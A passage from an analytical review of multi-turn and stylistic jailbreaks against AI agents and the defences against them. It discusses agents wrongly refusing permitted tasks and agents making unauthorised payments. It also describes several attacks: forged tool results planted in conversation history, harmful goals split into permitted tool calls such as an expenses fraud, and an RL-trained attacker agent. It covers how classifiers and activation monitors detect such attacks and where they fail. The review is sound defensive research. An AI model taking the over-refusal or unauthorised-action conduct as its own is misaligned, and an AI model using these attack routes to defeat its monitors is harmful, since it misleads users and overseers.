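Newer models can do much better in long conversations. Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *BLINDSPOT*, let an attacker model adapt its requests over an average of 14.7 turns. They tested 13 models and call their results preliminary:

| Model behind the agent | Unsafe actions completed | Permitted tasks wrongly refused |
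|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4% | 17% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 16% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41% | 30% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 58% | 33% |

The second column matters because an agent could avoid every unsafe action by refusing everything. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral Large 3 often misjudged which actions the rules allowed. They did badly on both measures, so their failures don't come from being too willing to help.

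These rates depend heavily on the test. Llama 3.3 70B completed 7% of the unsafe actions here but 94% in STAC. Results also vary for a single attack method. MT-AgentRisk splits a harmful task into several requests, and Li, He and colleagues measured a 53% success rate when they applied this method to their own tasks. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 84% on MT-AgentRisk's original tasks for six open-weight models without defences.

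### A payment contest with a different result

The strongest evidence against a general multi-turn effect on agents comes from a contest held between March and August 2026, in which a company offered the public $6,500 in prizes for tricking a simulated bank's payment agent. In *APort Vault*, Uchibeke (2026) replayed 4,371 of these attacks on 14 models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. One version of the replay sent only the attacker's final message, and the other sent all the attacker's messages in order.

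The main comparison covers three set-ups in which the agent could pay approved recipients but nobody else. An attack succeeded if money went to anyone else. No judge model was necessary, because the bank's records showed where the money went. Without any outside check on the agent's payments, the results were:

| Type of attack | Final message only | Whole conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Forged structured records | 1 in 2,184 | 112 in 2,183 |
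| Claims of authority | 5 in 18,885 | 13 in 17,666 |
| Direct requests for a transfer | 1 in 13,188 | 3 in 12,730 |
| Six other types together | 3 in 5,067 | 2 in 4,939 |

Using the whole conversation instead of only the final message greatly raised the attack success rate when the attack included forged records. Without forged records it made little difference, with success rates of 0.05% for whole conversations and 0.02% for final messages.

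Almost all of the 112 successes came from 103 attempts in eight sessions. In these, the attacker typed a fake result from the bank's tool for checking recipients, so the conversation seemed to show that the agent had already approved the recipient. This attack is similar to the forged markup described earlier. It worked on seven of the 14 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and failed on the rest, including all three Claude models and both Gemini models.

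Even this finding may have little to do with gradual persuasion. The published counts suggest that the fake result appeared in the final message in only 38 of the 103 attempts, so the single-message replay would have left it out of the other 65. The comparison would then mainly show that the attack works better with the fake result than without it. STAC also relied on a history that the agent had not produced, so both studies suggest that agents put too much trust in a conversation's record of what has already happened.

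The low rates do not prove that agents resist multi-turn attacks. The contestants had written their messages in reply to a different agent, and the replay could not adapt them to each new model's answers. In addition, all 140 forbidden payments came from just 24 of the 790 sessions, and 67 of them came from a single session, so one more skilled contestant could have changed the totals considerably.

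The contest also did not test harm by composition. A payment to an unapproved recipient breaks the rules in a single step, whereas in the expenses example every step is permitted and the money goes to a legitimate employee. In the strictest of the three set-ups, 79% of the replays led the agent to request a payment, nearly always to the approved recipient. Uchibeke notes that the approved list shows where the money went but not whether the person asking was entitled to send it, so some of those payments might have been harmful by STAC's standard.

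Uchibeke founded APort Technologies, which develops the authorisation system that the study benchmarks, and discloses this in the paper. The conflict of interest is mainly a concern for the comparison of agents with and without that system, and less so for the comparison of single messages with whole conversations, in which the company has no obvious stake. Uchibeke has released the data for others to check.

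### One agent talking to another

An attacker can also be another agent, such as one that writes to a company's assistant to arrange a meeting. In *David vs. Goliath*, Nellessen and Kachman (2026) trained a small model to attack in this way. The small model had no tools and could only send messages to a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, that had them. The attacker received most of its reward when the larger model carried out a forbidden action, so it learned by trial and error, without examples of successful attacks.

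The trained attacker succeeded 67.0% of the time on 41 tasks it had not seen in training. The same model, instructed to attack but without this training, succeeded 1.7% of the time, partly because the researchers had chosen tasks on which the untrained model nearly always failed.

The researchers expected the attacker to learn elaborate persuasion, but it settled on short, command-like messages. They therefore compared an attacker limited to one message with one that could send up to three. The best success rates during training were 73.1% with one message and 77.4% with three, and both attackers converged on similar tactics.

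This result suggests that an attack on an agent doesn't need a long conversation if the attacker can find the right wording. However, three messages leave little room for a gradual approach. Both figures are also the highest reached in training against a single target, and a different training method might have made better use of the extra messages.

The wording also worked unevenly on other models. It succeeded 56.0% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 40.7% for an untrained attacker using plain instructions. On Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-5 nano and Claude 3 Haiku, it succeeded 1% of the time or less. GPT-5 nano refused it more often than it refused the untrained attacker, perhaps because the unusual style looked suspicious.

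### Would a poem work on an agent?

Nellessen and Kachman's result is evidence that the form of a request can change what an agent does, but the form that worked was close to the opposite of a poem. Bisconti and colleagues, who tested poetry, and Galisai and colleagues, who tested five literary styles, scored only text answers.

Verse weakens refusal in many chat models, and Gupta and colleagues found that models with tools sometimes carry out requests they would refuse in chat. If these two effects add up, an agent could be more vulnerable to a poem than a chatbot is. But we can't assume that they add up, because the jailbreak-style framing in Gupta and colleagues' test made a clear difference to only one model in five.

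A poem also has to do more to succeed against an agent. A chatbot can respond to a metaphor with a general method, but a tool call needs exact details. Suppose a user asks an agent in verse to book a train to Leeds, calling the destination "the northern town of wool" and the date "the week's last working day". If the agent misreads either clue, it will book the wrong ticket, even if it is willing to help.

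Studies of rewording suggest that this is a real obstacle. *Lost in the Request* (2026) found that indirect and formal versions of harmless requests mainly made agents less likely to complete the required actions. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) describes a similar problem with harmful tasks from AgentHarm. A rewritten task may draw fewer refusals but also lead to fewer completed tool calls, so the researchers discarded versions that lost essential details. In Anthropic's preliminary test, an Opus 4.6 agent also performed worse under some jailbreaks.

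Disguising the action in a harmful request might matter more than disguising its subject. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) split harmful requests into parts and replaced each part with neutral wording. Replacing the action changed how often agents went ahead with a tool by 19 percentage points, while replacing the subject changed it by 8. The pattern held for six of seven open-weight models. However, the replacements changed the meaning of the requests as well as their style, so the study did not isolate the effect of style.

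Some literary attacks seem less suited to agents than others. The adversarial tales and mock theology are requests for analysis, which a model can fulfil by writing an essay without using a tool. A poem that ends in a direct instruction is closer to an ordinary request for action.

Chat results are also a poor guide to which agents would be vulnerable. Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted nearly all the machine-written poems but did badly in BLINDSPOT. Llama 4 Maverick failed on most of the adversarial tales, but Nellessen and Kachman's attacker almost never succeeded against it. These tests used different requests and scoring methods, so they don't show whether either model is safer as a chatbot or as an agent. To measure the effect of verse on actions, researchers would have to give the same agent the same task in prose and in verse, and record whether it refused and whether it completed the tool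 calls.

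## Defences and what each of them can see

A filter that checks one message at a time can catch a harmful poem, because the whole request is in that message, but it can't catch an expenses fraud made up of four steps that are each permitted. The observation scope of a defence is how much of an interaction it covers at once. If the scope is too narrow, some attacks will always get through, but a wide scope doesn't guarantee safety. In one test, agents told to review the whole conversation before acting still carried out at least 74% of the attacks.

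### The smallest scope that reveals the harm

In their review of multi-turn attacks, Li and colleagues distinguish three scopes of defence. A turn-level defence checks the latest message and answer, a session-level defence checks the full history of one conversation, and a cross-session defence links several conversations. The table applies these scopes to the attacks described so far. The review covers only multi-turn jailbreaks, so the rows for other attacks are our own extension.

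| Attack | Smallest scope | What reveals the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Poem with a direct request | One turn | The request, or a usable method in the answer |
| Tale or mock theology with an analytical task | One turn | Harmful detail in the text or the analysis |
| Instructions planted in a tool result | One turn | A command where there should be only data |
| Gradual escalation | One session | The direction of the questions |
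| Chain of permitted tool calls | One session | The combined effect of the steps |
| False memory that takes effect later | Linked sessions | The connection between the planted text and the later action |
| Several conversations that the attacker compares | Linked sessions | The shared goal |
| Goal split between separate sessions | Linked sessions | The answers put together |

A defence that sees only part of a conversation can sometimes still stop an attack late. If a gradual conversation ends with a complete harmful method, a filter on answers can catch it in that turn. A filter often can't catch a harmful tool call this way, because a command to delete old archives looks the same whether or not they hold the only copy of a document.

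Limited scope also doesn't explain why models answer harmful poems. A model's input includes the whole session, so its refusals can already be based on all of it.

### More refusal training

The most direct remedy is to train models to refuse harmful requests in more forms. Klerings and colleagues' training on varied grammar worked well against conditional requests, but verse and mock theology differ from ordinary prose in many ways besides grammar.

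Developers can also train models on dialogues, but a conversation can take far more paths than any training set can include. In *THRD*, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026) give this as a reason to look for defences that need no retraining, though they didn't test the claim.

A good test would be to train a model on several styles and then measure its refusals in a style it wasn't trained on. The test would also need harmless poems and stories, because a model could otherwise score well by refusing everything literary.

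### Classifiers for messages and answers

Anthropic has published figures on attacks, false refusals and cost for its jailbreak filters. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version, which used one classifier for users' messages and another for the model's answers. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what to allow. The rules permit, for example, help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most tightly controlled chemicals.

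Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version of the classifiers cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. That version also increased compute use by 23.7% and the refusal rate for harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the replacement, which checks each answer together with the conversation that led to it, because some answers make sense only in context. If a user's riddle calls Leeds "the northern town of wool", an answer that uses only the nickname doesn't reveal which city it is about.

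The new system works in two stages. A linear probe first scores the main model's internal activity as it writes. This costs almost nothing, because the model has already calculated those numbers. If the score is high enough, a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 checks the exchange too, and the system combines the two:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Training the probe raised a problem, because each training label covers a whole exchange, but a harmful answer may begin harmlessly. The researchers first averaged the scores over 16 tokens at a time, so that one odd word would count for little. They then weighted each position t by its averaged score zₜ:

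weight at t = exp(zₜ) ÷ sum of exp(z) over all positions

Positions that the probe scores as very likely harmful therefore have the most influence on training. The harmless opening has little weight, so the probe isn't penalised for rating it as harmless.

Human testers tried to get past four versions of the system. In this table, a serious breach is an attack that answered at least six of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give:

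| System | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Serious breaches | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First design, rebuilt for comparison | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The cost saving is clear, but the security gain is less certain. At the first design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious breaches on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The four systems also guarded different Claude models, and the researchers changed the questions and rewards between some tests.

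The size of the drop in refusals also depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from the 0.38% published for the first version to 0.05%. Compared with the rebuilt version in the table, the drop is about a third. The final system refuses slightly more often than the two intermediate ones.

No tester got the final system to answer all eight questions in such detail. Experts outside the reward programme got the third system in the table to do so, after substantial effort and with automated tools. The rules and questions all concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so the results provide little evidence about fraud, hacking or an agent's actions.

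### Tracking risk through a conversation

Ma and colleagues designed THRD, published in June 2026, to add up signs of risk over a whole session. It prompts a language model to rate the current message from 1 to 5, judge whether the history shows harmful intent, and in some cases judge whether the last reply could help someone do harm. It then calculates

risk = R + (1 − (R − 1)/4) × √(αh² + βr²)

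R is the rating of the current message. h is positive if the history raised concern on the previous turn, and r is positive if the last reply did. Otherwise they are zero. α and β set their weights. The history counts fully when the current message looks harmless (R = 1) and not at all when it has the top rating (R = 5). THRD adds a penalty if the risk has not fallen over three turns. When the risk gets too high, THRD refuses the message and everything else in that session.

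The researchers tested THRD with two automated multi-turn attacks, X-Teaming and Tempest, each on two sets of harmful requests. They compared it with two defences meant for single messages, applied separately at each turn. The table gives the range of attack success rates and the share of harmless questions each model refused:

| Defence | Attacks on Qwen2.5-7B | Harmless refused | Attacks on Llama 3 8B | Harmless refused |
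|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84–100% | 9.6% | 73–92% | 16.0% |
| PROACT | 3–67% | 19.7% | 2–47% | 16.8% |
| SAGE | 3–86% | 61.2% | 4–21% | 99.6% |
| THRD | 0.5–4.0% | 12.4% | 0.2–1.6% | 18.8% |

In one test on Llama 3, removing the check on the conversation history raised the attack success rate from 1.6% to 26%. Removing the check on replies as well raised it to 33%.

The order of the earlier messages seems to matter much less. Shuffling them raised the success rate from 0.7% to 1.3% on Qwen and from 0.8% to 1.2% on Llama. These changes are small, and the unshuffled rates also varied by about 0.2 points between the paper's experiments.

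THRD added 15 to 22 seconds to each turn on a single graphics card. Its false refusals may also do more harm than the table shows. The harmless questions came from XSTest, a set of standalone questions that only sound alarming, such as how to "kill" a computer process. In a long conversation, one false refusal would end the session for an innocent user.

### Telling an agent to check itself

The STAC attacks, in which several permitted tool calls add up to harm, are a harder test of session-level defences. Li, He and colleagues tried five defences that add text to the agent's standing instructions:

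- **Spotlighting** marks the user's text so that the agent can tell it from the developer's instructions.
- **Failure modes** warns the agent about ten common kinds of unsafe behaviour.
- **Summarisation** tells the agent to sum up what the user has been trying to achieve over the whole conversation.
- **Reasoning** tells it to weigh the harms and benefits of each tool call in light of the whole conversation.
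- **ToolShield** supplies safety guidelines drawn from earlier attacks in the same settings.

These are the attack success rates on GPT-4.1, where the attacker again had up to three messages:

| Defence | After the first attempt | After two follow-ups |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4% | 93.4% |
| Spotlighting | 85.3% | 92.5% |
| Failure modes | 85.1% | 93.2% |
| Summarisation | 79.3% | 87.0% |
| Reasoning | 58.6% | 86.7% |
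| ToolShield | 68.5% | 78.1% |

Reasoning looks like the best defence after one attempt, but most of its benefit disappears after two more messages. ToolShield kept more of its benefit, perhaps because its guidelines came from attacks in the same settings, an advantage a new system would lack.

The researchers tested the other four defences on three more agents. After two follow-ups, the attacks succeeded 80% to 81% of the time on Qwen3-32B, 74% to 83% on Mistral Small 3.2 and 86% to 93% on Llama 3.3 70B. These rates are lower than the 91% to 94% measured earlier without defences, but the runs may not be fully comparable. The judge rated 1% to 6% of the attacker's messages as harmful in the runs with defences, compared with under 1% in the earlier runs, so the attacker may have behaved differently.

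The summarisation and reasoning defences both covered the entire session, so a narrow scope can't explain their failures. The agents still missed the consequences or went ahead anyway. STAC's prewritten history also made the test unusually hard.

### Monitoring internal activity across turns

DART, which Wang and colleagues described in October 2026, monitors the agent's internal activity instead of asking it for a judgement. After each new message or tool result, it records the activity in one layer as a list of numbers, h. The researchers compare harmful and harmless runs to find a direction u along which they differ. DART then adds up the movement in that direction:

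total = (h₁ − h₀)·u + (h₂ − h₁)·u + … + (hₜ − hₜ₋₁)·u = (hₜ − h₀)·u

The middle terms cancel, so the total depends only on where the agent's activity started and where it is now. The separate terms still show which message moved the activity most. When the total passes a threshold, DART quotes that message back to the agent with a warning not to follow it.

Harmless conversations also drift, for example when an agent starts using tools, so Wang and colleagues removed from u the directions in which harmless runs vary most. On one benchmark, this raised the share of attacks detected from 7–40% to 60–85%, depending on the model.

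The tests covered six open-weight models on two benchmarks. In MT-AgentRisk, every turn advances the attack, while ASEval runs are ordinary except for a few harmful instructions.

| Benchmark | Attacks detected | Harmless runs flagged | Attack success without DART | With DART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-AgentRisk | 100% | 12% on average | 84% | 25% |
| ASEval | 60–85% | 0% | 97% | 52% |

An attack counted as a success if the agent's final reply was not a refusal, so these rates don't measure how often attacks caused real damage. On MT-AgentRisk, all the remaining successes came after DART had raised the alarm, so better detection would not have helped there, though a stronger response might have.

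The warning can backfire. In a separate test with planted instructions to steal data, it raised the attack success rate on Qwen3-8B from 33% to 87%. Wang and colleagues explain that some small models treat the quoted instruction as a new command.

DART added only 0.14 to 0.56 seconds per step, far less than THRD. However, it needs access to the model's internal activity, which companies that rent a closed model usually don't have. The researchers also fitted u to examples from the same benchmark they tested it on, so DART may perform worse on new kinds of attack. It raised no false alarms in 40 harmless runs per model, but with so few runs the true rate could be as high as 9%.

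### Rules outside the model

Conventional software can also check a tool call before it runs. The check doesn't depend on how the user phrased the request, so a payment requested in verse has to pass the same test as one requested in prose.

Uchibeke measured this in the payment contest described earlier. The software compared each transfer with a list of permitted recipients and limits, and blocked any that broke the rules. In the three set-ups with approved recipients, agents without the check made 140 forbidden payments in 76,842 runs. Agents with it made none in 69,297 runs, and 25,370 of those runs still included a successful payment.

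The study recorded no failures in 790 contest sessions, but the true rate could still be as high as 3 ÷ 790, or 0.38% per session. Zero failures is the expected result if the software works, because the check blocks exactly the payments that the study counts as failures. The more useful finding is that the agents could still make other payments. Uchibeke has a commercial stake in the check, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

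Rules that check one action at a time miss harm that comes from a combination of actions. Wang and colleagues found that AgentSpec, which checks each tool call against hand-written rules, never blocked an attack in their MT-AgentRisk test. Badly fitted rules also block harmless work. In a workplace-chat test, AgentSpec stopped every attack but blocked 50% to 90% of the harmless runs on two models.

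Rules can cover more than one step if the software keeps a running total. In the expenses example, a rule that adds up all claims from the same receipt would stop the second £90 payment, even in a later session, because the total is in the company's accounts. But someone has to think of that rule in advance, and many harms are harder to define than claiming too much on one receipt.

When harmful text is split between sessions, a defence has no such total to check. It would have to link the conversations, which is difficult if the attacker uses several accounts and intrusive for other users. Li and colleagues recommend testing whether defences can identify the combined goal, but they don't provide a test.

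### Who tried to break them

A defence that stops a fixed list of attacks may fail once attackers can react to it. The tests differ in how much freedom they gave the attacker:

| Defence | Attackers in the test |
|---|---|
| Training on varied grammar | Fixed rewrites of harmful requests |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ | People rewarded for finding weaknesses, for about 1,700 hours in the final version |
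| THRD | Automated attackers that reacted to replies but were not designed to beat THRD |
| STAC's five defences | An automated attacker that reacted to replies and, in a further test of the prompt-based defences, knew their exact wording |
| DART | Prepared attacks from two benchmarks |
| Payment check | Fixed replays of people's messages, plus a live contest |

Constitutional Classifiers++ has the strongest evidence of the six, because attackers could keep changing their approach. Attackers in the live payment contest could do the same. Nobody won the $5,000 prize for the contest's hardest level, where the check allowed no payments, but a ban on all payments is also the easiest rule to enforce.

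In the STAC test, GPT-4.1 played the attacker, and showing it the wording of the defence lowered its success rate by 7 to 10 points. This shows only that GPT-4.1 used the information badly. A skilled person might do better with it. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that attacks designed specifically for THRD might get past it more often.

### When most alarms are false

Even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is an attack, and a detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations. Out of a million conversations, 100 are attacks, and the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so only about 1% of its 10,094 alarms are correct.

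In general, if p is the share of conversations that are attacks, c the share of attacks caught and f the false-alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are right = cp ÷ (cp + f(1 − p))

The false-alarm rate makes an enormous difference. With the other two numbers unchanged:

| False-alarm rate | Harmless conversations flagged per million | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 119,988 | 0.08% |
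| 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.05% | 500 | 16% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 49% |

The first row uses DART's average false-alarm rate on MT-AgentRisk, and the third row uses the share of real traffic that Constitutional Classifiers++ flagged. The attack rate and the 95% are invented for illustration, so the last column does not measure either system's accuracy.

Poets, novelists and scholars could receive far more than their share of these false alarms. If 1% of harmless conversations involve poems or fiction, a detector could flag 20% of those and 0.8% of the rest and still have an overall false-alarm rate of about 1%. Cunningham and colleagues found a similar uneven pattern in science, where their probe flagged harmless requests more often than their other classifiers did. Developers could check for the same problem in literature by publishing separate false-alarm rates for poems and stories.

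Treating verse as suspicious would mostly flag harmless conversations. Of the same million conversations, 10,000 involve poems or fiction. Even if all 100 attackers used those forms, 99% of the literary conversations would be harmless.

A false alarm does less damage if it leads to a second check instead of a refusal. The probe in Constitutional Classifiers++ sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier. If that share included 95% of the attacks in our example, about one in 580 conversations at the second stage would be an attack, compared with one in 10,000 at the start. The second classifier can then clear most of the poets without their noticing. With payments, the software can hold an unusual transfer until a person approves it, which delays an honest user but doesn't end the conversation.

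## Why developers' benchmarks lag behind these attacks

OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2026 reports cover multi-turn attacks, repeated tries and agents' actions. For these two companies, that partly answers the common criticism that developers' published safety tests use plain requests, one message and one try, and so miss most of the attacks described above. The clearest remaining gap is style, because no developer seems to publish a separate score for verse or any other literary form. Scores from different companies are also still very hard to compare.

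### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish

A system card is a developer's report on a new model's abilities and risks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out on 3 September and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. The table also draws on Anthropic's cards for two earlier 2026 models, Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.

| Type of test | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
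| Single harmful messages | Yes, including a fixed set of jailbreaks | Yes |
| Multi-turn attacks | Yes | Yes, by subject |
| Restyled requests | No separate score for verse | No separate score for verse |
| Prompt injection | Yes, in-house and by an outside company | Yes, in-house and by an outside company |
| Adaptive attackers | Yes, for multi-turn jailbreaks | Yes, for prompt injection |
| Several tries | Yes, for jailbreaks and prompt injection | Yes, for prompt injection |
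| Agents' actions | Yes | Yes |
| False refusals | Yes | Yes |

Both companies have since released newer models. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November and GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Other developers may do more or less than these two. When Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon in November, it emphasised its pre-release testing with the US government, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026). Customers can learn from this who tested the model, but not how it performed.

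### Plain requests

A test of plain requests is easy to run and repeat, but once all models refuse nearly every request, it no longer distinguishes between them. Researchers call such a benchmark saturated. Ulurmak and Kurban cite an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks, 29 of which showed high or very high saturation. Age was only part of the reason. About 55% of the benchmarks over five years old were saturated, but so were 43% of those under two years old.

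A saturated test can hide a model's weakness to stylised prompts. In Icaro Lab's humanities benchmark, for example, Moonshot AI's and Anthropic's models looked about equally safe on the plain requests but very different on the rewritten versions.

OpenAI found that its standard tests had become relatively saturated, so it added a harder set called Production Benchmarks. These are conversations based on difficult examples from real use, chosen because OpenAI's existing models did not yet handle them ideally. This method keeps the test hard, but it can only cover styles that users have already tried and OpenAI has noticed.

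OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreaks depends less on users. The prompts were written by attacker models that were instructed to get past earlier GPT models and may well have used verse or fiction. But OpenAI describes the prompts by subject (biology, violence and cyber-attacks), so readers can't tell how Astra handles any particular style.

Anthropic seems to have come closest to publishing a result on style. According to NeuralTrust, the security company behind the Echo Chamber attack, Anthropic says in its card for Opus 5 that the model is more susceptible to requests presented as fiction, role-play or mock-ups. This admission is useful, but a rate with a plain-prose baseline would be more useful.

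MLCommons is another partial exception, because it also applied a variety of known jailbreak techniques to its plain requests. Bisconti and colleagues modelled their poetry test on the MLCommons test, replacing the jailbreaks with verse. In both tests, the researchers applied the same method to every request without tailoring it to individual ones.

The jailbreaks raised MLCommons' rate of unsafe answers from 20% to 40%, and verse raised Icaro Lab's from 8% to 43%, but the two teams judged the answers differently. The formula for judging errors from the first section shows how much that could matter. If the true rate for plain requests was 8% in both tests, and MLCommons' judge flagged every unsafe answer but also 13% of the safe ones, MLCommons would measure 20% for plain requests. Its 40% for the jailbreaks would then correspond to a true rate of about 31%, and verse would lead by 12 points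 instead of 3. Other assumptions would give other gaps, especially if the tested models differed too. A fair comparison would require running both sets of prompts on the same models with the same judge.

MLCommons' test also shows why any collection of known jailbreaks tends to lag. Someone has to discover a technique, publish it and show that it works before a benchmark can include it.

### Single messages

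Until recently, there was good support for the criticism that developers test only single messages. VentureBeat reports that when Promptfoo, which makes software for testing AI systems, tested GPT-5.2, the jailbreak success rate rose from 4.3% at baseline to 78.5% in multi-turn scenarios. Some of the rise may come from the extra tries that a longer conversation allows. OpenAI's system card for the model had no equivalent figures.

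OpenAI reports a multi-turn test for Astra, using attackers derived from its internal red-teaming exercises. The attackers can probe the model and change strategy over several turns based on its answers. OpenAI scores each answer on whether it could meaningfully help someone do harm, which is a stricter test of a successful attack than counting every answer that isn't a refusal.

Anthropic's results show why a company should run both single-message and multi-turn tests, since they can reveal weaknesses on different subjects. On single messages, Anthropic found Opus 5.5 slightly less safe than Opus 5, mainly on requests about illegal drugs. In multi-turn tests, the newer model did better on biological weapons but worse on surveillance and influence operations.

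Averaging results can hide a successful attack. OpenAI simulates long conversations about mental health and self-harm, and reports the share of the model's replies that comply with its policies. If every conversation had 20 replies and exactly one was unsafe, the model would score 95% despite failing in every conversation. The measure makes sense for tracking how a model generally treats vulnerable users. It would be a poor way to score jailbreaks, because the attacker needs only one harmful answer, and OpenAI does not use it for that.

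Attacks that spread a goal over several sessions are even harder to test. OpenAI has made a start with safety context, a safeguard that combines warning signs from separate conversations. It tested Astra with and without this safeguard on conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals the danger. These tests imitate people at risk or planning violence, who may give hints without meaning to, rather than jailbreakers who deliberately split a request between accounts.

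### Text instead of actions

Gupta and colleagues found that some models refuse a request in chat but carry it out when they have tools, so a chat score can be a poor guide to an agent's safety. Both companies now test agents as well.

Anthropic's results for Opus 5.5 show what a chat test can miss. Anthropic describes the model's performance in ordinary conversations as broadly comparable to Opus 5's. But when writing code or operating a computer as an agent, it refused malicious requests least often of the models Anthropic compared. It also helped most often with harmless and dual-use security work, so its low refusal rate may partly reflect a greater willingness to help with everything. Anthropic ran these tests without the extra safeguards it applies in its products.

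OpenAI grades the actions that Astra takes as well as its final reply. One set of tests uses simulated workplaces with e-mail, browsers and sales software, where ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions make mistakes likely. OpenAI counted the harmful outcomes with and without a written policy that tells the agent when to ask the user for approval:

| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
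|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any harmful outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it should not go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message to outsiders | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

For transactions, adding the policy to the older model helped almost as much as switching to the newer model. A safety score for an agent therefore means little unless the developer also reports the agent's instructions.

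These tests measure whether an agent makes harmful mistakes in difficult conditions, not whether a user can talk it into a series of permitted steps that add up to harm. OpenAI includes harmful requests in its other agent tests, but it bases those tests on difficult examples from real use, so they would cover an attack like the £360 expenses fraud only if users had already tried something similar.

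### Fixed attacks

A fixed set of attacks tends to make a new model look better than its predecessors. OpenAI says GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol have lower refusal rates on its fixed set partly because attackers designed the prompts to beat earlier models. None of the prompts were designed to beat Astra.

The same problem may affect OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the attackers developed those prompts against Sol or its predecessors, part of the gap comes from how OpenAI built the test. A fairer comparison would give the attackers equal time with each model.

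A fixed set of test prompts can also miss many attacks that would work. In Franco's test of Claude Opus 4.8, an attacker that adapted its wording to the model's replies succeeded far more often than six fixed disguises did.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both moved beyond fixed attacks in some of their tests. OpenAI's multi-turn attackers adapt to Astra's answers. The contents page of Anthropic's card for Opus 4.6 lists a section on adaptive attackers, but it is part of the prompt injection tests. For jailbreaks, Anthropic says in its card for Claude Sonnet 5 that it updated its multi-turn tests on surveillance to keep up with changing threats and attackers' behaviour. Regular updates shorten the lag but don't remove it, since attackers can still change tactics between updates.

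### One try

As the repeated-tries formula showed, a model that usually refuses may still answer someone who keeps asking. OpenAI allows for this in its multi-turn jailbreak test. With a budget of n attacks, Astra passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them:

defence success with n attacks = share of cases in which all n attacks fail

This share can only stay level or fall as n grows, so OpenAI plots it against the budget. If the curve levels off, some requests probably resist every attack the attacker knows. If it keeps falling, a more persistent attacker would probably get more harmful answers.

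Anthropic and OpenAI also report how often prompt injection succeeds over repeated tries, in tests run by the security company Gray Swan. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, the attack success rate after 15 tries was 2.0% for Opus 5, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. OpenAI reports 8.5% for Astra after 15 tries, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. We can't conclude that Opus 5 is four times as safe as Astra, because the attacks and safeguards may have differed between the two companies' tests.

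The Decoder also reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 test scenarios. By the Wilson formula, that result is compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 3%, so the sample doesn't support the word "solved" in the article's title.

### Scores that do not compare

Ulurmak and Kurban found no single protocol that covers the different aspects of safety and that developers apply consistently to their leading models. Companies use different attackers, numbers of tries, judges and ways of reporting. The public benchmarks HarmBench and StrongREJECT standardise important parts of testing, but a company can still choose which results to publish.

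Even one company's scores may not be comparable over time. OpenAI warns readers not to compare Astra's results directly with those in its earlier system cards, because its policies, graders and test data change. Instead, it reruns older models on the new tests and prints the results side by side. That makes comparisons within one card reasonably fair, but a customer choosing between OpenAI and Anthropic has no similar set of results.

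Ulurmak and Kurban treat a system card as authoritative about the developer's stated method, but not as independent evidence of how safe its model is compared with others. This seems right, because a company has little reason to misdescribe its tests but has commercial reasons to choose tests on which its newest model does well.

### Tests that become training material

Once developers know a test, they can train a model to pass it without making the model safer in general. This is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. It can happen by accident, if the test questions end up in the training data. It can also happen through ordinary safety work, when a company finds a successful attack and trains its model to resist it.

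OpenAI's prompt injection results may show this effect. The company has an automated attacker called GPT-Red and uses the same approach to train and test its models. On the in-house test, Astra failed to resist 0.21% of the planted instructions, compared with 3.77% for the earlier model, an 18-fold reduction. On Gray Swan's attacks, the failure rate fell only about threefold, from 27.0% to 8.5%.

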